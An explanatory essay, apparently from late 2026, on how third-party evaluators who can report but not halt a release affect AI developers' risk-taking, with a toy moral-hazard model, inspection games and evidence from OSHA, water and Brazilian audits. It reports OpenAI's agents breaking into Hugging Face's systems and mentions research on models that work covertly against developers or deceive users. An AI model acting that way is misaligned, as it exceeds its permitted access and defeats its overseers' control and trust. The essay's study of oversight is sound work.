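# How auditors who can report but not stop a release affect AI developers' risk-taking

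## What an auditor without enforcement power is

An auditor without enforcement power is an outsider who may examine an organisation and report on it, but cannot halt its work, fine it or take away its licence. Election monitors and ceasefire observers usually work this way, as do the bodies that now test the most advanced AI systems. The companies that build those systems, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, largely decide for themselves when a model is safe enough to release. In 2026, several of them agreed to let outside evaluators examine their work more closely, in some cases from desks inside the company.

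Suppose such an evaluator finds, a week before a planned release, that the model helps with dangerous biology that its safeguards should block. The evaluator reports this serious fault to the developer, who can fix it, postpone the release or go ahead regardless. The evaluator may influence that decision, but it may have had a larger effect in the preceding months, when the developer already knew an evaluation was coming. The developer may have tested more thoroughly so as to have nothing to hide, tested less because it trusted the evaluator to catch what it missed, or taken care only over the parts the evaluator would see.

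*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) suggests that developers who expect an independent review may invest in stronger safeguards earlier. Its evidence is that government testers in Britain and the United States found safety problems in unreleased models, and the developers dealt with them before release. This shows developers fixing problems that someone else found, which is different from taking more care beforehand.

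In November 2026 METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, published its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, which examines Anthropic's assessment of the risk from models that automate AI research. METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the company's models as of July 15, about sixteen weeks earlier, was low. But METR also thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. METR could publish this disagreement but could not require Anthropic to treat the threshold as crossed.

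### Four powers

People use the word "auditor" for bodies with very unequal powers. The power to see is access to what is being audited, which for an AI developer means the model, the training records and the staff. The power to publish is the right to tell outsiders what the auditor saw. The power to recommend is the right to propose changes and expect an answer. The power to halt is the authority to stop an activity until someone fixes the fault, either by direct order or by withholding a licence.

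| Body | See | Publish | Recommend | Halt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR | What each developer agrees to show | Yes, within agreed terms | Yes | No |
| UK AI Security Institute | Unreleased models, by agreement with developers | Yes, some findings | Yes, to developers and to government | No |
| Financial auditor | The company's books, with the law behind the request | A formal opinion on the accounts | Yes, mostly in private to management and the board | No, but it can refuse a clean opinion |
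| Aviation regulator | Designs, factories and airlines, by law | Yes | Yes | Yes: it can refuse to certify an aircraft or ground a fleet |

Aviation also has a body that can recommend changes but not order them. The US National Transportation Safety Board investigates crashes, publishes its findings and proposes remedies, and the Federal Aviation Administration decides whether to make the remedies mandatory. *Outsider Oversight* (Raji, Xu and colleagues, 2022) points out that the Board has also investigated crashes of self-driving cars. The US Food and Drug Administration, by contrast, already reviews medical AI tools before they reach the market and can refuse them.

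The financial auditor is the most useful comparison for AI. It cannot close a company down, but the law requires many companies to have one. Lenders, investors and stock exchanges read its opinion and may act on it, so a refusal to sign can badly damage a company. AI evaluators have much less leverage. No law required third-party evaluation of AI models when NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* appeared in autumn 2026, and the European Union's AI Act only recommends it to large developers. Raji and colleagues treat what happens after an audit as a separate design choice from the auditor's independence and access, and warn that an audited company could ignore the results.

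In practice, an auditor can have some of these powers without the others. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) includes contract terms under which outside testers saw unreleased models but needed OpenAI's written approval to publish. An evaluator without any authority can also have influence by recommending changes and keeping the option to publish. After reviewing part of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, METR (2026) said it expected the company to revise the public version along the lines METR anticipated in its updated review, and promised a further review if other changes affected its opinion.

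### The evaluators and the audit they have in mind

In a typical AI evaluation, researchers give a model a series of questions or scenarios and analyse its responses. Some evaluators measure what a model can do, others look for bad behaviour, and a few also examine the developer's safety procedures. METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) measures how well models carry out long tasks on their own and reviews developers' risk reports. Apollo Research looks for models that work covertly against their developers' intentions. SecureBio specialises in biological risks, Transluce examines the quality of developers' own tests, and Goodfire analyses the inner workings of models. The UK and US governments also run testing bodies, the AI Security Institute and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation.

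Until recently these organisations mostly saw a finished model shortly before its release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that this is too late, because a model can do harm while the company is using it internally, long before release, and because the danger depends as much on the controls around the model as on the model itself. In July 2026, for example, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Apollo argues that no test of a final version could have caught this. It proposes embedded evaluators, outside assessors who work inside an AI company for a period with access to internal material.

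For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), METR received access from Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI to each company's most capable internal models, including the raw text in which a model works through a problem before answering.

*Frontier AI Auditing*, published in January 2026, gives the fullest account of where this work might lead. Its many contributors include people from METR, Apollo Research and Transluce. In it, Brundage and colleagues distinguish verification, which confirms whether a particular claim by a developer is true, from evaluation, which measures the properties of a system or the organisation behind it. An audit, as they define it, does both, with deep and secure access to non-public information, and covers the whole company as well as its models. They want auditors to state the conditions under which a conclusion holds and to withdraw it when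 those conditions no longer hold, because a sound judgement about an AI system can become outdated within days or weeks.

The paper proposes four AI Assurance Levels because auditors vary so much in how much they take on trust. At the lowest, AAL-1, the auditor relies heavily on information from the company and can draw conclusions mainly about a particular system. Brundage and colleagues place the best current practice at this level and recommend it as a baseline for all frontier developers, roughly those within a year of the state of the art. At AAL-2, the auditor sees more non-public information, relies less on the company's word and assesses risk across the company. Brundage and colleagues want the most advanced developers to reach this level soon. AAL-3 and AAL-4 are not yet technically or organisationally feasible. An auditor at AAL-4 could rule out that the company was deceiving it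 about anything important.

All of this concerns what an auditor can see and how far outsiders can believe the auditor's findings. An auditor at the highest level would be very sure of a fault but might still only be able to report it. The paper acknowledges this limit. It describes auditing as a complement to regulation and says that auditing needs standards that companies have strong incentives to meet.

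AI auditors may not yet have firm standards to audit against. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, thinks that talk of "verifying" and "auditing" is premature given the state of the science. Developers seldom make standardised safety claims that an outsider could confirm or refute, and nobody has a settled method for measuring whether a powerful model would try to escape human control. An accountant who finds that an invoice is missing can cite the rule that required it, but an AI evaluator who finds a worrying pattern of behaviour may have only an argument, which a developer that wants to release the model can dispute.

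### Moral hazard, and what would count as risk-taking

Moral hazard occurs when people take more risk because someone else bears part of the loss and cannot fully see what they do. Insurance is the standard example. Suppose a warehouse owner can spend $5,000 a year maintaining the sprinklers, which cuts the yearly chance of a $1 million fire from 2 per cent to 1 per cent. This saves $10,000 a year on average, so an uninsured owner has good reason to pay for it. If an insurer covers 90 per cent of any loss, only $1,000 of that saving goes to the owner, who neglects the sprinklers because maintaining them costs more than that.

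This happens only if someone else bears part of the loss and cannot see the conduct. If the insurer could check the sprinklers, it would charge a careless owner $9,000 more in premium, the extra amount it expects to pay out, and the upkeep would be worth the money again.

Both conditions plausibly hold for an AI developer. If criminals use a model to attack a hospital's computers, the hospital and its patients bear much of the loss, and neither they nor the public can see which tests the developer skipped. An auditor can reveal skipped tests but doesn't shift the loss to the developer. The insurer got the sprinklers repaired by changing the price. An AI evaluator sets no price, so its report makes the developer more careful only if a customer, a court, a regulator or the company's own staff act on it. The auditor may even make the developer less careful, much as insurance does with an owner,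 if the developer counts on the auditor to catch its mistakes or share the blame for them.

Risk-taking here means choices that raise the chance of serious harm, such as less testing, weaker safeguards or an earlier release. The harm may come from deliberate misuse, a system's unintended behaviour, theft of a model or data, or wider social effects such as addiction to AI, which are the four categories used by Brundage and colleagues. The definition is based on choices because harm is a poor measure of risk-taking. Catastrophes are rare, and a reckless developer can be lucky for years.

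An outsider could record evidence of a developer's choices, such as how much time it allows for testing. According to NPR, SecureBio and OpenAI agreed on five business days for SecureBio to evaluate the Astra model before its public release, but SecureBio ended up with four. Under a voluntary standard among evaluators, an independent evaluation often needs at least twenty. An outsider could also record a postponed release, a safeguard that the company weakened between a test and the launch, or a slowdown in training like those that Cotra notes OpenAI and Anthropic both reported after the incidents of summer 2026.

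Incident counts are harder to interpret because they rise when more things go wrong and also when more people are looking for problems. For example, ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that California's attorney general has called the Hugging Face break-in one of 80 incidents that showed a loss of control at OpenAI.

Evaluators mostly study models, but managers are the ones who take risks. An evaluator can establish that a model deceives its users and never learn whether the company cut its safety testing to meet a launch date. The blogger thezvi complains in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that none of the four assessments OpenAI announced in November 2026 checks whether the company keeps its own safety commitments. The best data also exist only where an evaluator was present. The public knows about SecureBio's four days because SecureBio was there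 to disclose them. A developer that invites no evaluators leaves no such record, so it is hard to say whether auditors change anything.

### The selection problem

People don't normally assign observers at random, so observed and unobserved parties differ before any observing begins. This selection problem can make observers look more or less effective than they are. Peacekeepers, for example, tend to go where violence is worst. Comparing deaths in places with and without them could therefore make them seem to increase killing, even if they save lives everywhere they serve.

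With companies the error may go in the opposite direction, since careful firms may be the most willing to invite auditors. Suppose that careful developers leave two serious faults in each release, careless ones leave six, and only the careful ones ask for an audit. Audited releases will have four fewer serious faults, even though the audits changed nothing. For the same reason, comparing the four companies in METR's pilot with those outside it would reveal little about METR's effect. Brundage and colleagues worry about a practical consequence of selective participation: responsible developers bear the costs of auditing while the public stays exposed to the weakest firms.

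AI developers may not belong with the careful volunteers, though. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised evaluators "employee-like access" only after details of the Hugging Face attack had come out, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). A company that calls in auditors after a public disaster is more like the war zone. Comparing that company with its own past would not isolate the auditors' effect either, because a developer will probably tighten its controls after a disaster with or without auditors, and the auditors would get the credit. The more convincing studies of observers are therefore those in which chance decided who got one, or in which researchers could compare the same party's conduct when watched and unwatched.

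### The position in late 2026

By late 2026, leading developers were publicly promising outside assessment. In September, executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, SpaceXAI and Nvidia signed a voluntary White House accord pledging, among other things, to work with an independent auditor or evaluator. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) reported on October 15 that a METR team had begun to receive employee-like access, and it named SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture as further evaluators. A month later, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced pilots with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, on terms that several safety researchers consider much narrower than Altman's promise. None of these evaluators can stop a release. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators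 sometimes place inside banks. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, rejects the comparison, arguing in part that Anthropic could revoke any authority METR has over it. Gyges is right about this, because METR is there at Anthropic's invitation, whereas a bank supervisor answers to a regulator with legal powers over the bank.

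## A simple model of the developer's choice

An auditor who can only report affects a developer's decisions by changing the consequences of being careful or rushing. The simple calculation below can show when this makes the developer more careful and when it makes the developer less careful. Its numbers are invented, so it shows how the factors interact but not how large any of them is at a real company.

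### Care, haste and the auditor's report

A developer preparing a release can be careful or hasty. Care costs c, which covers extra testing, staff time and a later launch. Haste avoids this cost but raises the probability of an accident from pC to pH. An accident costs the developer L in lawsuits, lost customers and repairs. L excludes harm to other people that the developer never pays for.

The auditor then examines the work. If the work was hasty, the auditor detects this with probability d and publishes an adverse report. The developer then loses R, the report cost, as regulators, courts, customers, investors or staff react. If the auditor misses the haste, it issues a clean report, as it always does for careful work. If an accident follows a clean report, the developer can point to the report, which removes a share s of the loss L. The auditor cannot stop the release, so the developer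 releases the system even after an adverse report.

Suppose an accident costs the developer $1 billion, and its probability is 0.10 after hasty work and 0.02 after careful work. The developer then loses $100 million on average if it is hasty and $20 million if it is careful. Without an auditor, the developer benefits from being careful if care costs less than the difference, $80 million. More generally, the cost of care, c, must be less than (pH − pC)L, where pH and pC are the probabilities of an accident after hasty and careful work, and L is the developer's loss from an accident.

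With an auditor, a careful developer pays c plus the part of its expected accident loss that the shield leaves, (1 − s)pC·L. A hasty developer pays R + pH·L if the auditor catches it, and only (1 − s)pH·L if the auditor doesn't. Weighting those two outcomes by d and 1 − d, and comparing the result with the cost of being careful, gives the amount by which the auditor moves the threshold:

d(R + s·pH·L) − s(pH − pC)L

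The part before the minus sign favours care, because a hasty developer risks both the report cost and the loss of its shield. The part after it favours haste, because a clean report covers part of the loss from an accident, so the developer saves less by preventing one. If there is no shield, s is zero and the expression reduces to dR, which cannot be negative, so in this model an observer can increase risk only through the shield.

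The table shows the threshold when a clean report removes half the loss (s = 0.5).

| Case | Detection (d) | Report cost (R) | Care pays if c is below |
|---|---|---|---|
| No auditor | none | none | 80 |
| Weak detection, cheap adverse report | 0.2 | 50 | 60 |
| Strong detection, cheap adverse report | 0.6 | 50 | 100 |
| Weak detection, costly adverse report | 0.2 | 300 | 110 |

A developer for which care costs 70 is careful without an auditor, because care reduces its expected accident loss by 80. Now suppose there is an auditor with weak detection, and an adverse report costs the developer little. Careful work then has an expected cost of 80, which is 70 for the care plus 10 for the half of its expected accident loss that remains. Hasty work has an expected cost of only 70, from a one-in-five chance of losing 150 and a four-in-five chance of losing 50. The developer therefore becomes hasty,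 and the accident probability rises fivefold, from 0.02 to 0.10, even though the auditor is honest and catches one hasty release in five.

With a report cost of 50, the auditor has to detect haste at least 40 per cent of the time to avoid doing harm. If it detects haste only 20 per cent of the time, the report cost has to be at least 150. An auditor that never detects haste but still issues clean reports lowers the threshold to 40, half its level without an auditor. An auditor that detects haste more than 80 per cent of the time makes developers more careful even if nobody reacts to an adverse report, because developers want to keep the shield that a clean report provides.

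Many developers would make the same choice in every case in the table. A developer is always careful if being careful costs it 30, and always hasty if it costs 150. The auditor affects the choices of developers whose costs fall in between.

### What detection and the report cost depend on

Better detection raises the threshold more than a proportionate increase in the report cost does. In the weakest case, doubling d from 0.2 to 0.4 raises the threshold from 60 to 80, while doubling R from 50 to 100 raises it only to 70. This is because a developer that the auditor catches both incurs the report cost and loses its shield, and a higher d makes both losses more likely. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion about organisations that hold personal data. In its simplest model, an organisation complies if compliance costs less than the probability of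 detection multiplied by the sum of the penalty and other resulting losses. The paper recommends working on detection more than on penalties.

It also gives an example of how low detection can be. An auditor who inspects 8 of an organisation's 20 controls, and notices a fault in an inspected control 80 per cent of the time, has a 32 per cent chance of catching any particular fault. In the illustration, that would be too low at a report cost of 50. Three annual audits raise the chance to about 69 per cent, but an AI developer may have released the system long before the third. *Timely inspection and deterrence* addresses this by setting a critical time, the longest interval within which an inspector must detect a violation for the agreement to work. For an auditor hoping to influence a release, that time may be a few days.

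R depends on what other people do with the report. *Media and responsible AI governance* (2025) treats media commentators who investigate AI developers as a possible form of "soft" regulation. It cites an earlier finding by the same group that safe development required users to base their trust in developers on how effective the regulators were. If users trusted every developer equally, whatever an auditor found, R would be close to zero. Evidence from other industries can indicate how large R is in practice.

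The shield could come from a court, a contract or public opinion. It differs from the safe-harbour provisions that Brundage and colleagues describe, under which a company can receive a reduced penalty or immunity if it finds a violation through systematic auditing, discloses it promptly and corrects it. The shield in the illustration, s, also protects a hasty developer whose fault nobody noticed.

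### If the auditor could halt the release

If the auditor can also halt the release, a developer caught rushing must do the careful work after all, at cost c, and loses a further 50 through the delay. The auditor then issues a clean report, so the developer bears no separate report cost. With a detection probability of 0.2, the developer is better off taking care in advance only if that costs less than 52.5, compared with 60 when the auditor can only report.

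The developer with a cost of 70 is still hasty, but the auditor now forces a repair in one hasty release out of five, so the accident probability falls from 0.10 to 0.084. Halting a release can therefore fix problems the auditor catches even if it doesn't make the developer more careful beforehand.

The power to halt even makes some developers less careful. A developer whose cost of care is 55 is careful if the auditor can only report, and its accident probability is 0.02. If the auditor can also halt the release, the same developer is not careful and the probability rises to 0.084, because being caught costs it 115 instead of 150. When the auditor can only report, a developer that is caught pays 50 for the adverse report and bears the full expected accident loss of 100. When the auditor can halt the release, the developer pays 105 for the repair and the delay, but then expects to lose only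 10, because the system is safer and the shield applies again.

This depends on how often the auditor catches haste. In general, with a delay cost D, care in advance pays if c is below

(1 − s)(pH − pC)L + dD/(1 − d)

As the detection rate d rises, a hasty developer becomes more likely to have to do the careful work anyway and face a delay as well. When d is 0.6, the threshold is 115 for an auditor that can stop a release and 100 for one that can only report. With these costs, the two kinds of auditor lead developers to take equal care in advance when d is 0.5.

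An auditor without the power to halt a release may still obtain the same repairs if it shows the developer its findings before publishing them and agrees to check again after a repair. For the developer with a cost of 70, repair and delay together cost 120. Once an adverse report is public, the repair would save at most 90 in expected accident losses, so the developer does not fix the fault. Before publication, the repair also avoids the report cost of 50. This brings the saving to 140, so the developer makes the repair voluntarily. This would fit the fixes developers made after the British and American government tests. But a developer that expects such a second chance has as little reason to be careful early as one that expects a halt.

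### Inspection games

Game theorists have studied a related problem, the inspection game, since the arms control talks of the 1960s. An inspector with limited resources checks whether an inspectee is keeping its promise to obey a rule that it would gain by breaking. Dresher (1962), in *A Sampling Inspection Problem in Arms Control Agreements*, considered an inspector who may examine only a fixed number of events, such as seismic tremors under a nuclear test-ban treaty. The inspectee can count the inspections as they are used. If it commits a violation during an inspection, the inspector catches it and the game ends.

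*Recursive Inspection Games* (von Stengel, 2014) analyzes a game with two periods and one inspection. The inspectee gains 1 from a successful violation and loses 1 if caught. If the inspector inspects in the first period, the inspectee can safely violate in the second. Otherwise, the inspector will inspect in the second period, so the inspectee obeys. The inspector does best to inspect in the first period with probability one third. An inspectee that violates in the first period then succeeds two times in three, for an average gain of one third. Waiting has the same average gain, because the inspectee gains 1 if the inspection has already happened and nothing otherwise.

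Maschler (1966), in *A price leadership method for solving the inspector's non-constant-sum game*, allowed the inspector to announce its inspection probabilities in advance. The inspectee cannot respond with its own announcement, because it has already promised to obey. Maschler also dropped the assumption that one side's loss is always the other's gain, because a detected violation is bad for both sides. The inspectee is penalized, and the inspector has failed to prevent the violation.

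The announcement can make a large difference. Suppose that the inspector loses 1 from an undetected violation and 0.5 from one it catches. By von Stengel's formulas, the inspectee in the two-period game violates in the first period with probability two thirds if the inspector makes no commitment. If the inspector commits to the one-third chance of an early visit, the inspectee obeys as long as an inspection remains, and the inspector's average loss falls from two thirds to one third. The inspectee still violates in the second period if the inspector has already used its visit. The commitment has to be believable, because an inspector facing an obedient inspectee would rather save the inspection for later. To make it believable, von Stengel imagines a roulette wheel whose odds both sides can verify.

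The developer in the illustration is in a similar position to Maschler's inspectee, because it knows d before it chooses and the auditor does not change d afterwards. If the auditor could adjust, heavier penalties might achieve less. In the two-period game without a commitment, tripling the penalty leaves the chance of an early violation at two thirds, because the chance of an early inspection falls from a third to a fifth and offsets the harsher penalty. The last row of the table above, in which a costly adverse report makes up for weak detection, therefore assumes that the auditor keeps looking just as hard when the stakes rise.

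*Governing AI Forgetting* (2026) also assumes that both sides choose at once, as with an unannounced visit. It models audits of whether an AI operator has removed people's data from a trained system. The operator chooses how thoroughly to remove the data, and the auditor chooses how intensively to inspect. This auditor has enforcement powers, so an operator that fails the inspection must pay a fine and correct the fault, and the correction makes its system less useful.

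*Inspection games* (Avenhaus, Von Stengel and Zamir, 2002) surveys applications of these games to arms control, accounting and environmental surveillance. It treats inspection as a statistical test on data that the inspected party may have manipulated to hide a violation. The illustration leaves out such manipulation, since d stays the same whatever the developer does to conceal its haste. This omission matters for AI because much of an evaluator's evidence comes from the company it is evaluating.

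Inspection games leave out the benefit an AI developer gets when it can use a clean report in its defence. In the version that von Stengel solves, an inspectee gains nothing from having passed an inspection, and an inspector with more inspections always does better. The developer's benefit from a clean report is why a weak auditor can be worse than none in the illustration, a result that Dresher's game cannot produce.

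### A model of AI auditors

These models take the auditor's ability to detect a violation as given. Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2024), in *Both eyes open*, ask whether AI auditors would pay to acquire that ability. In their model, the government requires audits. There are 50 auditors and 50 AI companies, and each auditor chooses to be high-quality or low-quality. In the main results, a high-quality auditor catches unsafe work 60 per cent of the time and a low-quality one never does. Being high-quality costs an auditor 1 unit unless the government covers it.

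The companies see what kind of auditor they face and then race to bring a new AI capability to market. Skipping safety work makes a company faster but may cause a disaster that makes it lose the prize. If the auditor catches a company being unsafe, the company must slow down, in the main case to half the speed of a safe one. Over time, companies and auditors each copy whichever of their peers are doing best.

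Bova and colleagues compare two ways a government could pay the auditors. Under what they call Adversarial Incentives, it pays a bounty for each unsafe company an auditor catches. Under Vigilant Incentives, it pays every auditor and takes the money back if it later discovers that the auditor missed an unsafe company.

The bounty fails because companies learn to behave safely when they see a high-quality auditor, so that auditor catches nobody and earns nothing. Auditors then stop investing in quality, and the companies become unsafe again. At the values used in the paper, the bounty would not cover the cost of quality even if every company were unsafe, since a 60 per cent chance of earning 1.2 is worth only 0.72. Bova and colleagues find that spending more on bounties doesn't help either, because auditors who deter unsafe behaviour lose the income that paid for their quality. Vigilant Incentives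 avoid this problem by paying auditors while companies are behaving well. A payment slightly larger than the extra cost of quality is enough to make high-quality auditing common, though some auditors still become complacent and some companies still take risks.

This result comes from developers that are safe only when the auditor is good. For example, the developer with a cost of 70 is hasty when detection is 0.2 and careful when it is 0.6. Bova and colleagues also warn that an auditor's reputation works like a bounty if people trust the auditor more the more unsafe behaviour it exposes, and it needs that trust to win further work. Nonprofit evaluators that need publicity for their findings could face a mild version of this.

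Two of the model's assumptions make it more favourable to auditing than conditions in late 2026 justify. The first is that auditors can have an unsafe company slowed down, which METR and Apollo Research cannot do. The second is that a clean audit never reduces what a company pays after a disaster, so a low-quality auditor is no worse than none. In the illustration, such an auditor cuts the threshold for care from 80 to 40. Bova and colleagues do note, outside their equations, that an auditor under a company's influence may act as a smokescreen and be worse than no regulation. They also find that auditing works less well with about ten competing AI companies, which is closer to the number at the frontier, than with fifty.

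### What the illustration leaves out

In the illustration, careful work always earns a clean report, but real auditors sometimes raise false alarms. In *Imperfect Inspection Games Over Time*, Rothenstein and Zamir model an inspector who can both miss real violations and report ones that never happened. If the auditor condemned careful work with probability f, the threshold for care would fall by f(R + s·pC·L). Where an adverse report costs 300, false alarms on one in ten careful releases would lower the threshold from 110 to 79, slightly below its level with no auditor. False alarms could thus add to the shield's push towards haste. Without a shield, they would push developers towards haste only if the auditor condemned careful work more often than hasty work. The chapter *Inspector Leadership* points out that both sides want to avoid false alarms. Avoiding them may be difficult in AI, where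 evaluators have few firm standards to apply.

The cost of care also depends on competitors, because a month of extra testing costs a developer more if a rival will launch during that month. If competition raised c from 70 to 105, even the auditor with strong detection and a threshold of 100 would not keep the developer careful. An auditor that examined every competitor at once might ease the pressure, but the illustration has only one developer, so it cannot show this.

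The model also omits displacement. A developer could move its risky work to where the auditor does not look, which would lower d without making it any more careful.

Finally, a clean report may bring extra sales. A careful developer always gets them, while a hasty one gets them only when the auditor misses its haste. Sales worth V therefore raise the threshold by dV, just as a higher report cost would. Extra sales worth 100 would stop the weakest auditor in the table from reducing care, but customers probably would not care that much about a clean report. Even *Closing the AI Trust Gap* (2026), which argues for independent certification of AI systems, accepts that certification may not change behaviour if buyers do not care enough about it.

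## When exposure alone changes conduct

In the illustration, the weak auditor did harm when the developer's loss from an adverse report was 50 and did good when it was 300. The auditor has little control over the size of that loss. It is large when someone who reads the report is able and willing to hurt the developer, and the report contains what that reader needs to act. Even a dry report can end a career if it contains evidence a prosecutor has been waiting for, while a harsh report that nobody reads does almost no harm to the developer.

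### Who can act on a report

| Reader | What the reader can do | What the reader needs from the report |
|---|---|---|
| Regulator | Fine, order changes, withhold a licence | A breach of a rule it enforces, with evidence it can check |
| Court | Award damages or convict | Facts about who knew of the fault, and when |
| Customer | Buy elsewhere | A simple comparison with rival products |
| Insurer | Raise the premium or refuse cover | Something that predicts losses it would have to pay |
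| Investor | Sell, or press for new management | A fault large enough to affect profits |
| Staff | Complain, bargain, quit | Detail about their own workplace, from a source they trust |

Exposure can affect a company through its customers. After the 2010 oil spill that killed 11 workers, BP's sales volumes and margins fell significantly, according to research cited in Johnson's 2017 draft of *Regulation by Shaming*. But customers can only leave if they have an alternative; a motorist can use another petrol station, while a household usually can't change its water company. Customers also care most about faults that affect them, and an AI model that helps a stranger make a weapon may still serve its paying users well.

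A report can teach staff something new even about their own workplace. Johnson describes a 1984 study in which Viscusi and O'Connor gave workers information about the hazards of their jobs. The workers then wanted higher pay and were more likely to quit. AI researchers could have similar leverage over their employers if they are hard to replace, though they would probably need details that a public report leaves out.

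Readers of an audit report also react to what they expect others to do. An investor may sell after an adverse report only because a lawsuit now looks likely, and an insurer may raise its premium for the same reason. This makes it hard to separate the effect of exposure itself from the effect of expected punishment.

### What publicity added to enforcement

The best test of publicity comes from workplace safety in the United States. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) and its state counterparts inspect fewer than one in a hundred workplaces a year. OSHA can fine employers, but before 2009 most of its regional offices issued few press releases about the fines. In May of that year, headquarters told all its regions to issue a press release when an inspection led to penalties of at least $40,000, or $45,000 in some regions. OSHA sent these releases to local newspapers and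 trade publications. In April 2009, a region that already followed such a rule issued a release announcing penalties of $73,275 at a poultry plant in Gainesville, Georgia, and describing its missing guardrails. The local newspaper ran the story the same day.

In the published version of the study, Johnson (2020) used the cutoff to avoid the selection problem. An employer fined $41,000 is much like one fined $39,000. OSHA had not announced the cutoff, and Johnson found no sign that employers or inspectors were steering penalties to one side of it. Yet an employer just above the cutoff was 25 to 30 percentage points more likely to appear in a press release than one just below. Johnson then counted the violations that inspectors found over the next three years at other workplaces in the same industry within five kilometres. He measured compliance with inspections that OSHA had planned in advance,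 because publicity might have changed how often accidents and complaints triggered other inspections.

The American Economic Association's *Regulation by shaming* (2020) found that these neighbours had 73 per cent fewer violations after a press release, while a typical OSHA inspection reduces later violations at the inspected workplace by 48 per cent. The neighbours also had fewer serious accidents, so the improvement went beyond passing inspections. Johnson estimates that OSHA would need 210 additional inspections to achieve as much as one press release. The 2017 draft also found a large effect but conservatively put the number at 40 or more, which suggests that the exact figure depends heavily on how it is calculated.

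In the illustration's terms, the press releases raised the report cost for employers who had not yet been caught, while the fine stayed about the same. These employers now knew that a bad inspection could put them in the newspaper.

Drinking water provides a second test, though here the observed party writes the report about itself. A 1996 law requires American community water systems to tell their customers each year about any violations of drinking-water standards, starting with violations in 1998. Systems serving up to 500 people need only supply the report on request. Larger ones must publish it, for example in a local newspaper. Those serving at least 10,000 must mail it to customers, and those serving at least 100,000 must also put it online.

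*The impacts of the "right to know"* (Bennear and Olmstead, 2008) covers 517 water systems in Massachusetts from 1990 to 2003. It estimates that the larger utilities, which had to mail their reports, reduced total violations by 30 to 44 per cent. The sample was too small to separate the effect of mailing a report from that of publishing it.

Baker, Bennear and Olmstead (2022), in *Does Information Disclosure Reduce Drinking Water Violations in the United States?*, returned to the question with data on 46,900 water systems nationwide. They matched systems above each size threshold with similar ones below it, then compared how violations changed in the two groups once reporting began. The duty to publish reduced health-related violations by about 33 per cent, or roughly four a year for every hundred systems. Violations fell immediately and stayed lower throughout the four years they could observe.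 Mailing the report had no significant effect in their main comparison and a small effect in another. Having to publish the report therefore seems to have mattered more than mailing it to customers.

Some of this improvement may not be real, because Baker and colleagues counted recorded violations, and a utility can avoid recording one by choosing when and where it takes samples. Earlier research had found water systems doing this, but checking for it nationally would have required paper files for each of the 46,900 systems.

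### Whose reaction changed the conduct

In the workplace study, the pressure on employers after a press release came from workers. Johnson compared places with strong and weak unions, measuring union strength by the share of a county's workers who belonged to a union and by whether the state had a "right-to-work" law, which limits unions' power to collect fees. Where unions were strong, employers improved safety substantially after a press release about a neighbour, even if their own workers had no union. Employers did not improve at all where unions were weak. The press releases contained the same kind of information in both places, but workers could use it to demand safer conditions or higher pay only where unions were strong.

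In the water study, it is much harder to find a reader with any leverage. Nearly all the utilities are local monopolies, and about half are publicly owned. Customers can switch to bottled water, but drinking accounts for so little of the water a utility sells that its sales would barely fall. The Transparency Policy Project found that the reports had improved little over the years in scope, quality or use. Baker and colleagues found no consistent difference in how utilities responded according to local income, race, education or voting, which counts against political pressure as an explanation.

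They think the utilities most likely learned to run their systems better, but had no data on internal procedures to test this. The utilities had been reporting violations to the authorities for years, so they cannot simply have discovered that they were breaking the rules. Managers who have to publish their failures every year may pay more attention to preventing them. If so, a report can change conduct even when no outsider reacts. This evidence supports making organisations disclose their own failures more strongly than it supports sending in an auditor.

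Brazil has directly tested the use of outside auditors. Since 2003, its federal government has picked municipalities by public lottery and sent 10 to 15 auditors to each to check how it spent federal money. In Chaval, in the state of Ceará, auditors found that a representative of the mayor had withdrawn R$1,200 from a school-bus budget and could not show where it went. The reports go online and to public prosecutors, the federal police and the municipal legislature.

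Avis, Ferraz and Finan (2016), in *Do Government Audits Reduce Corruption?*, compared municipalities undergoing a repeat audit with others undergoing their first. A lottery decided which municipalities had been audited before, so the two groups should otherwise have been alike. Those with an earlier audit had about 8 per cent fewer acts of corruption, but no fewer acts of mismanagement, such as missing paperwork, which prosecutors seldom pursue.

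The reduction is modest. In a sample of reports, auditors found that about 30 per cent of the money they examined had been diverted. If the sums fell in proportion to the number of corrupt acts, more than a quarter would still be diverted after an audit. However, the comparison leaves out any effect of the programme's existence, because municipalities that had never been audited also knew that the lottery might pick them.

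Two groups of readers seem to have mattered: prosecutors and police, and the mayors of nearby towns, who learned from the news what had happened to their neighbours. An audit raised a municipality's chance of a police crackdown on corruption or a conviction of its mayor by 20 per cent, from 2.6 to 3.1 per cent, and by about 35 per cent in places with their own judicial district. Each additional audited neighbour reduced corruption by 7.5 per cent in places with a local AM radio station, but Avis and colleagues found no such effect in places without local media.

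Avis and colleagues fitted a model of mayors' choices to the data and attributed 94 per cent of the reduction in corruption to the risk of consequences other than losing an election. Those consequences include both legal punishment and damage to a mayor's reputation. The rise in crackdowns and convictions makes legal risk the more likely explanation, but it doesn't show how the 94 per cent divides between the two.

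### Exposure without punishment

In both the Brazilian and the workplace studies, exposure came with a threat of punishment. Evidence from American paper mills may help separate the two. Large mills have to report their own water pollution every month, so the regulator learns of a violation whether or not it acts on it. *Regulator reputation, enforcement, and environmental compliance* (Shimshack and Ward, 2005) followed 217 mills from 1988 to 1996, during which the mills committed 423 violations and regulators imposed 24 fines.

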